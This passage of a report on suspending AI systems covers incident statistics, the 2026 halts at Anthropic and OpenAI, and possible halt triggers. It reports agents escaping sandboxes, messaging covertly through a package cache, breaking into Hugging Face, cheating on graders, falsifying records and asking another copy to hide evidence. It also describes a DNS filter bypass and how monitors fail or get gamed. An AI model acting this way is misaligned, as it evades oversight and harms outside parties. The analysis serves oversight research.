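Perez also studied what happens in practice, using 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near harms involving AI. He dropped 187 reports in which the AI was incidental. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every case using a fixed set of questions, and Perez resolved their disagreements by rules he had set beforehand.

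| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A decision by a company or other private body | 76 |
| A regulator or other government body | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |
| Total | 1,213 |

About 80% of the systems therefore kept running at least until the harm was complete. Technical cutoffs, which most resemble automatic circuit breakers, were the least common kind of stop. Most of the other stops came from people with the authority to intervene, as when US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

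Not all 972 cases were missed halts, because Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez recorded no stop because the collision was already over. A halt could have helped only if it had come before the collision.

Perez also asked what had been missing. In 340 of the 972 cases someone could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632 a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require it or the technology did not exist. The answer changed with how independently the system acted:

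| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agent that acts over several steps with little supervision | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

Perez mainly concludes that, across all the cases, stopping harmful AI is more often a legal problem than a technical one. For agents, the figures suggest the problem is more often technical, so a law like the Kill Switch Act might let an official order a stop that no engineer could carry out. But of the 30 agents for which the technology was missing, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software, which is too few to show what would stop a software agent.

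The share of cases classified as legal gaps also depends on how researchers treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread online. Perez classified these harms as legal gaps because no cross-border duty or remedy existed, although he also noted that reliable screening was not technically possible. A researcher who gave more weight to the screening problem would classify many of these cases as technical gaps instead.

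The classification is uncertain. Before Perez resolved their differences, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop had been possible in only about 60%. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, they scored 0.46 and 0.32. Scores on this measure tend to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. Such errors could not close the gap between 972 and 241, but the finer divisions are less certain, and Perez calls the classification by autonomy among the least reliable.

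The database collects reports of things that went wrong, so cutoffs that prevented harm may never appear in it. For the same reason, it can't show how often people stopped harmless systems, which anyone setting a threshold also needs to know.

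## How AI systems were actually suspended in 2026

Written thresholds played little part in the AI suspensions of 2026. The US government ordered the first major suspension, in June, without a published criterion, and AI companies decided on most of the later ones themselves. OpenAI's began after its agents broke out of the environments where it was testing and training them.

### The order of June 12

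On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strict safeguards. It relied heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block requests that could help an attacker. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon worded requests in a way that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite the classifiers. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, effective immediately, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both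 models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites.

The halt came three days after the release and affected many more users than the order covered. An exchange can halt a single stock because every buy or sell order names the stock, but Anthropic had no similar label to identify which users the order covered, so US citizens lost access too.

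The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days.

The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. To get the requirement lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Only the classifier addressed the reported fault. Most of the promises concern future models, which suggests that the two sides were negotiating about more than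 the fault. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

Anthropic's tests suggest that this was a false halt. Many less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the other models are publicly available, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

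The government has not shown its evidence for the halt. Perez notes that it disclosed no specific national-security finding and has not published the order or stated its legal basis. It could argue that on June 12 nobody knew how much further the technique might go, and that a mistaken halt would do less harm than waiting to find out. An executive order on AI that the President signed earlier that month does not say who may halt a model's release. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request that summer, under protest and on the basis of voluntary agreements alone.

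Anthropic complained afterwards that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a discovery like Amazon's. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to score techniques for getting around safeguards. The score depends on how much ability a technique adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily people can find and use it. Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures immediately in the most severe cases, but has not promised to withdraw the model.

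### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's summer suspensions followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, which had fewer safeguards than its public products, could exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not supposed to have internet access or contact with agents on other tasks. But the sandboxes could download software from an internal server called Artifactory, and the agents found ways to misuse that server.

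The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a first note for other agents on the server | |
| Late May | Reached the internet through the server | An OpenAI team saw the notes and the internet access |
| June 26 | Gained administrator access to the server | |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident |
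| July 8 | Regained internet access and started a new message board | OpenAI finished rebuilding the server |
| July 10–12 | Found exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems | |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| July 19 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |

An internal research model, about as large as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, drove most of the attack. Perez reported that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups that investigated the attack, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and 700 had joined it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

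The agents were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. But after reading about the test online, they believed that the grading software also checked how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the software had no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

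OpenAI missed two good chances to stop them. In late May, a team noticed the message board and the unauthorized internet access, but the people who led the July response did not know about the board or what it meant.

The server's failure in July caused an unplanned halt to OpenAI's tests. The security team blocked a known route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet by July 8. The repairs did not make the restart safe, because staff had fixed the faults they knew about without understanding what the agents were doing.

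Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. The agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network on July 13, and they kept running for six more days. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and 54 days after they first reached the internet. OpenAI connected the runs to the attack the next day.

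### What OpenAI stopped, and what it restarted

Over the following weeks, OpenAI widened the halt from one test to much of its research. It described the steps in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18:

- Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet.
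- It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model tries tasks and scoring software rewards the attempts that succeed.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did work on products. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the model behind the attack.

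OpenAI had reason to stop training as well as testing. Its investigators found that complex cheating and unauthorized messages between agents both increased during a training run that helped produce the model. Training had then reinforced the cheating. A new model trained the same way might have learned the same behavior, even if OpenAI had never run the old one again.

Stopping the agents also failed to remove what they had stolen or created. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that in a separate test, a different internal model found signing-key material left over from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential.

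OpenAI had no reopening rule ready, so it wrote the requirements during the halt. It required stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code, more barriers between research systems and the internet, and closer monitoring. Staff then decided for each project whether it could resume. Safety work had priority in moving to the new environments.

The largest run restarted on August 28, after OpenAI put the new requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. OpenAI itself wrote the requirements, judged whether it had met them and paid for every day of delay. Its judgment may have been right, but outsiders had no stated result to check, such as a test the model had to pass.

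OpenAI built a test of that kind, but presented the results as evidence for releasing its Astra model, not for restarting the run. It gave agents the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets around them to see whether the agents would attack those targets instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The difference is large, but the agents in July had spent much of their effort working out how they would be scored. A model that recognizes a trap might avoid it and still misbehave elsewhere.

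An earlier halt at OpenAI followed a similar approach. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company on a model trained to work alone for long periods. When the model reached the limits of its sandbox, it sometimes tried to get out. OpenAI paused internal access, created new tests from these failures, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. Such tests catch repeats of known failures and give staff a more definite basis for deciding whether to restore access than a general impression that the model has improved.

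### Anthropic's narrower pause

In mid-August, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model practices tasks. A developer can remove the risky environments while the model trains in the rest.

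Anthropic's two statements are therefore compatible, because it could pause some training environments without pausing the models themselves. Its policy, under which it has promised delays only in certain competitive situations since February, does not appear to have required this halt. In August the company had in effect named the failure of its safeguards as a condition for stopping, but this was not a measurable trigger.

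### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's August announcement also contained the closest thing to a circuit breaker that any of these companies adopted in 2026. It works in stages:

1. Software checks signs of the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or piece of a word.
2. If something looks suspicious, more powerful automated systems examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. They look for behavior such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
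3. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it sends its most serious alert to the safety, security and research teams.
4. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For Astra, the monitoring covers all tool use inside the company. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

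Like a circuit breaker, the rule sets a trigger and a response in advance. It also requires staff to stop when they are unsure. Anyone who wants to continue a training run must show that the alert is false, and nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous to stop it. OpenAI adopted the rule after a team had seen warning signs in late May and nothing had been stopped.

But a market-wide halt stops trading before anyone investigates, whereas OpenAI's staff investigate while the activity continues. Their investigation is more like the 15-second limit state that comes before a price-band pause, though OpenAI allows its staff 30 minutes.

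The full delay can reach an hour, because OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up concerning activity, and the pause may begin 30 minutes after the alert. Knight Capital's entire accident took less than an hour. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent gave another a deadline of six minutes.

The rule also leaves a lot to judgment. Someone had to decide which security boundaries are critical and set the confidence level at which the software sends its most serious alert. The staff who decide whether a problem has been ruled out include the research team, which may want its run to finish. OpenAI did not say who prevails if the teams disagree, or whether "the activity" means one agent or every run of the same kind. The Next Web wrote that a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in time, but OpenAI wrote only that it expects staff to pause the activity.

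On August 26 the company said it was also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully autonomous shutdown.

A more automatic form of suspension already applies to customers. When OpenAI announced safeguards for Astra's public release, it said that classifiers would stop potentially unauthorized actions. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In software that other companies build on the model, the task stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but each false halt affects only one task.

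OpenAI has offered one piece of evidence that the rule could have prevented the July attack. It ran its new monitoring on records of the incident and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so thirty minutes would have been fast enough. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from investigating the attack to make the monitoring better at catching this kind of behavior, so the result may overstate how well the system would have worked. The alert would also have prevented the attack only if staff had acted on it.

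### September 20

The next serious incident shows why that assumption matters. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes it, drawing on OpenAI's report. During a training run, an agent had to identify a blog post's author from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed that the task came from a known benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's questions from the stored pages and looked for the answer there. That also failed, so the agent tested its network connection.

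The agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, the service that computers use to look up internet addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. It checked that the chatbot could name the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and four asked for more ways to reach the web.

News reports disagree about the date of the incident. NDTV gave September 2, while The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gave September 20. OpenAI's report also gives September 20, and its later post confirms this, since training resumed on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul*). September 2 is probably a typo for September 20.

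OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff became confused about whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) called this a failed kill switch in its headline, though only the automatic control failed.

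Two and a half hours is five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows. It is unclear whether this alert was ranked among the most serious. If it was, staff broke the rule a month after OpenAI announced it. Otherwise, the ranking was at fault, because an agent had reached the internet from an environment designed to prevent that. Nobody reported damage to outside systems from the delay, but a delay that long could matter a great deal in a repeat of July's attack.

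OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This time it said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming of its own defenses. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. Because the wider pause began after OpenAI stopped the first run, it probably lasted somewhat less than 11 days.

The second condition required OpenAI to do the red-teaming but did not state what result would be good enough. OpenAI sent teams of AI agents to look for ways out, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying they found weaknesses in "almost every one" of the services that still had some outside connection. Some agents escaped their sandboxes, and some found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to have no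 contact with. OpenAI patched the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It then reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit.

In addition to making the repairs, OpenAI resumed training without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead. It will restore wider access once better safeguards "justify" it, but it did not say what those safeguards would have to achieve, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Restarting with fewer permissions is sensible when a repair might not have fully worked, because any remaining fault can do less harm.

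OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened, so nobody outside the company could object to the conditions beforehand. METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Rules and decisions

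Only two of these halts were closely tied to a criterion written beforehand. One was OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra in August, under its Critical threshold. The other was the September 20 stop, which OpenAI had meant to be automatic but which a person had to carry out.

People decided on the other halts at the time rather than in advance. OpenAI described its summer pause as carrying out a general commitment to respond, including by slowing or stopping, whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. The commitment specifies no measured quantity or threshold, so OpenAI could have kept training in August without clearly breaking it. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, explained the slowdown as a matter of judgment, saying in an interview quoted by thezvi that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was "a good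 time to slow down".

The wider September pause came closer to following a rule. OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe enough to run, relied partly on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet, and the incident disproved it. OpenAI could have set a rule in advance that any such breach would stop every run that relied on this assumption, but it decided to stop them only after the incident.

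The table compares the halts whose dates are known.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What set it off | A report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Agents' attack on Hugging Face; in August, also Astra's test results | An agent in training reached a public chatbot |
| Who noticed | Amazon researchers | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security monitoring | OpenAI's monitoring and a human reviewer |
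| Time from behavior to halt | Within 3 days of release | 54 days from first internet access, 8 days from first code run at Hugging Face | About 2.5 hours from the reviewer's acknowledgment |
| Scope | Both models, all users | Cybersecurity tests, then many research runs and some training | One run, then all training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Duration | 14 days for some Mythos 5 users, 19 days for Fable 5 | 2 weeks for some training, until August 28 for the largest run | 11 days; permanent for the model involved |
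| What allowed resumption | A new classifier, security commitments and government approval | New security and monitoring requirements, written during the halt | Repairs and red-teaming, then a restart without live internet access |
| Criterion written beforehand | None published | Critical threshold for Astra work; otherwise a general commitment | An automatic stop that failed; none for the wider pause |

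## What an AI trigger could measure

The S&P 500 is a convenient trigger because anyone can look it up, it changes every second, and an outside company calculates it. A trader who wanted to fake a 7% fall would have to sell huge numbers of shares at a loss.

No AI developer has a number like the stock index that triggers a market halt. A trigger might instead use confirmed boundary violations, the rate of alerts from monitoring software, traffic among agents, or test scores. The measure has to be clear enough that people agree on whether it has reached the threshold, and available quickly enough to leave time for a halt. It should also be hard for the measured system to manipulate.

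| Measure | Clear? | Fast? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed boundary violations | Only if someone wrote down the boundary and the unit of counting | Slow, because people have to review records | Partly; an agent can hide what it did |
| Rate of monitor alerts | The count is clear, but its meaning often isn't | Yes | Partly; a system can learn what the monitor misses |
| Traffic among agents | Yes, if the agents should not communicate at all | Yes | Partly; agents can switch channels |
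| Test scores | No, they depend on scoring choices | No | No, if the system recognizes the test |

### Confirmed boundary violations

A boundary violation is an act the operator has prohibited, such as reaching the internet from a sandbox that should have no connection. It counts as confirmed once someone has checked the records. Confirmed violations are the measure closest to what people worry about, and checking the records first makes a false halt less likely.

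Counting violations is harder than it sounds. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge for agents 122 times on simulated networks, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, which the maintainer refused to do.

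A rule requiring AISI to stop testing after five violations would have triggered whether it counted actions (19) or runs (10). But AISI wrote that the 19 actions were not separate incidents. They clustered into a few connected behaviors, mostly one agent's sustained effort, and those behaviors might count as one violation or four. If the boundary was the sandbox, the count is zero, because none of the agents tried to break out. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and had not told them to leave strangers alone.

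Using rates does not solve this problem. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, which is 21% of the 43 runs that used it. The tenth was one of 35 runs that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models accounted for none in 44 runs. However, one agent had left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, and 21% is a poor estimate of the chance that the next run would go wrong. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge by permitted means.

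The behavior began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, security software flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then spent hours and days working out what else had happened. Waiting to confirm five violations would have delayed the stop, so a single serious violation should probably be enough to trigger a suspension. A boundary that software can check by itself, such as a ban on any outside connection, also removes the wait for a human reviewer.

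### The rate of monitor alerts

Monitoring software can count suspicious sessions long before anyone confirms what happened in them. A hypothetical example shows how much such a count can detect.

A company runs a million AI sessions a day. Its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which produces 1,000 false alerts on an average day. If each false alert is independent of the others, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the daily count normally varies, is:

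√(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32

The monitor also catches 90% of bad sessions, in which an agent does something that ought to stop it.

| Bad sessions that day | Extra alerts | Expected total | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 1,009 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 90 | 1,090 | 2.8 |
| 700 | 630 | 1,630 | 20 |

Ten bad sessions can't be detected from the daily alert count, because the number of false alerts often changes by more than nine from one day to the next. Seven hundred, about the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face, would stand out. A rule that halts the system at 1,095 alerts, three standard deviations above normal, would be triggered on a harmless day only about once every two years. About 105 bad sessions would give an even chance of triggering it.

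But a trigger that only counts alerts gives them all the same weight. Ten agents inside a payment system could do far more damage than 700 that cheat on a quiz, so the company also needs a way to act on a single serious alert.

The calculation depends on the false alerts being independent, which is doubtful. A software update or a newly popular request can make the monitor wrongly flag many sessions for the same reason. Suppose false alerts come in batches of 100, and the number of batches varies randomly around ten a day. The average is still 1,000 alerts a day, but the standard deviation rises to about 316. The 630 extra alerts from 700 bad sessions are then only about two standard deviations above normal, and an excess that large would occur on about one harmless day in 40.

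A company that set its threshold at 1,095 alerts by assuming independence would now halt on about two in five harmless days. If it raised the threshold to about 1,950, again three standard deviations above the mean, it would take more than 1,000 bad sessions to create a 50% chance of a halt.

The correlation that does this is tiny. For *n* sessions, a false alert rate *p*, and a correlation *ρ* between the false alerts of any two sessions:

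standard deviation = √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

With a million sessions, a *ρ* of just 0.0001 raises the result from 32 to 318. Nobody would notice such a small correlation by comparing pairs of sessions, so the company has to track how its daily totals vary over enough days to include a few updates.

It can also count alerts in smaller groups. If it divides the million sessions into 200 groups of 5,000, each group has five false alerts a day on average. Ten bad sessions in the same group raise the expected total from 5 to 14, so a threshold of 14 catches them about half the time. With independent alerts, some group would reach 14 by chance about once a week, but the false halt would stop only 0.5% of the company's work. Price bands similarly limit the disruption from a false halt by pausing only one stock. The approach fails if the bad sessions are spread thinly over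 many groups.

A second check helps more. If a slower, better monitor rejects 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones, a day with ten bad sessions leaves about ten false alerts and eight real ones, and staff can read all 18. OpenAI's 30-minute rule relies on this kind of sequence. But the improvement depends on the two monitors making different mistakes, and language models with similar training might well make the same ones.

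### Traffic among agents

For the agents that attacked Hugging Face, any message between agents would have been a better trigger than a count of alerts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated, so a single message between them was enough to show, without statistics, that the isolation had failed.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), produced for METR and Redwood Research, reconstructs the timing. An agent posted the first message on the main board on the evening of July 8, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of July 11. A halt at the first message, or even at the thousandth, would have come more than two days before that.

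Such a rule would not have required anyone to know what the agents were planning. The investigators needed six days on OpenAI's premises, about 1,300 transcripts and some $400,000 in computing credits to find that out, and they published their findings on August 26.

Someone would still have had to recognize the traffic. The agents wrote messages by creating folders in the cache of the server that supplied their software packages, which required only permission to install packages. A meter on an ordinary messaging channel would have read zero. The agents had also started a different board about five hours earlier. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, describes several communication platforms in this incident. Closing one channel may move the traffic to another, much as traders who fear a halt can move their orders to a smaller market. A rule should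 therefore cover every place that one agent can write to and another can read.

Normal message traffic is also no longer zero when agents are supposed to cooperate. A team of programming agents might send ten times as many messages on a hard task as on an easy one. The operator then needs a reference value for normal traffic, and false alarms on busy days become a problem again.

The pattern of traffic might help in that case. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described the July agents as having organized themselves into a sprawling hierarchy. Wijk and colleagues estimated that one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. An agent that suddenly directs hundreds of others is suspicious if nobody gave it that job. But the investigators knew what to look for, and they sorted the messages with AI tools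 they called often unreliable. They did not test whether an automatic rule would have flagged this agent without also flagging legitimate coordinators.

The records may be false, too. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, showed evidence that an agent had run one command while making it look like another. The investigators saw only small tests, but could not rule out larger cases that they had missed. The corruption of stock price bands in June 2024 was caused by a faulty update, but an AI system that can write to the records behind its own trigger can corrupt them deliberately. The readings should come from equipment outside the agents' reach, and a failure to report should be grounds for a halt.

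### Test scores

A capability threshold needs a test, and a test score looks as dependable as a stock index. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon" on software tasks, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can run without stopping, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

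The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide how to score the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
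| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

If a policy required a halt at 50 hours, the standard method, which counts cheating as failure, would let the model continue, and the other two would stop it. People could agree on everything the model did and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. The standard method may understate what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it avoided. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a high threshold.

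METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That is reasonable for an expert, but a trigger can't work this way, because a rule based on the assumption that each new model follows the trend will miss a model that jumps ahead of it.

METR also lacked the independence of an index provider. OpenAI supplied the access, and its legal and communications staff had to approve the published post. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it also said readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A binding trigger would need a tester who can publish a bad result without the company's permission.

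Test scores take too long to produce and are too easy to dispute to be used for stopping a system that is already misbehaving. They could be more useful for deciding how strict a faster rule should be. A company might let a weak model keep running until several alerts have come in, but stop a model with strong hacking scores at the first alert.

### Systems that recognize a test

Traders, too, react to the market's trigger. In the magnet effect, they sell early because they expect a halt. But those sales are real, so the index correctly shows the lower price. If the early selling causes a mistake, it is a halt that comes too soon, which everyone can see.

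An AI system that recognizes a test can distort the reading in the opposite direction by behaving well during the test and badly afterwards. The reading then stays below the threshold although the danger hasn't changed. The system isn't halted when it should be, and people may learn of the mistake only from the damage.

There is good evidence that current models reason about how people are testing them. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation itself. OpenAI also reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior. The July agents at OpenAI spent days working out how software would grade them. Much less is known about how far this reasoning changes models' behavior. AISI could not say when its agent realized it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed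 it was in a fictional exercise, and called the evidence so far mixed.

An agent might attack a real project because it thinks the project is part of a game, or behave well because it suspects a trap. Both cases cause trouble for a trigger, because the alarming result in the first and the comforting result in the second may not carry over to ordinary use.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could catch such behavior. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in the number of alerts could therefore mean either that models misbehave less or that they hide it better, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone.

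A measure should stay reliable for longer if it comes from a monitor that reads every session in ordinary use, because the system has no unwatched period to exploit. The system may still learn what the monitor overlooks. Companies can check for that by planting staged violations and tracking how many the monitor catches. If the share falls from 90% to 50%, the alert count has become less trustworthy. However, staged violations test only the tricks that staff have thought of.

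Training also affects what a trigger can detect. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents put much effort into falsifying the record of their actions but little into falsifying their written reasoning. METR credited OpenAI with not training its models against the chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on them to conceal their intentions there. If a company penalized its models in training whenever the monitor raised an alert, it would get fewer alerts, but possibly because the models had learned to hide the behavior it looks for.

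### Tiered halts in a market of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind borrow the circuit breaker directly from finance. They consider a future in which no single AI system can do everything a person can, but a network of specialized agents can. They would confine these agents to a controlled market with automatic halts, where each agent has a registered identity and a known owner.

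Possible triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. A sudden jump in test scores could lead to a quarantine and limits on computing power. Responses would come in tiers, the lowest of which would charge fast-moving agents more for each transaction or limit how often they can use a service. The highest would pause all non-essential activity.

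Tiers make false alarms less disruptive because the first response can be mild. In the invented example, the company could slow its riskiest sessions at 1,095 alerts and stop everything only at 1,950. If false alerts came in batches, it would slow those sessions on two harmless days in five, which would be a nuisance, but stopping everything that often would be intolerable. China's experience in 2016 is a reason to set the tiers far apart, so that reaching the first does not simply mean the second is about to follow.

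After a halt, people would analyze the anomaly, and full operation would resume once they had classified it and, if necessary, contained it. This condition suits AI better than a timer, but it is still weak. OpenAI's staff could fairly have said they met it when they rebuilt the package server in early July, but the agents were soon back on the internet.

The proposal gives no thresholds. It also works best when agents transact through a market, where their activity can be counted, but the July agents passed their messages through a software cache.

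Stock markets publish their circuit breaker thresholds, the first of which is 7%. Tomašev and colleagues instead recommend thresholds that change and that AI agents don't know, because they expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed number, for example by spacing out their transactions. They compare this approach to a financial audit. Their reasoning follows Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once somebody optimizes for it.

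Keeping a trigger secret has two drawbacks. Outsiders can't tell whether a company obeyed a rule they have never seen, though an independent auditor could hold the numbers and check. A hidden trigger might also lead agents to search for it. The July agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. A company that relies on a hidden trigger therefore has to protect it like any other valuable secret. Every halt also gives the agents a clue about where the threshold lies.

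### Accidents and adversaries

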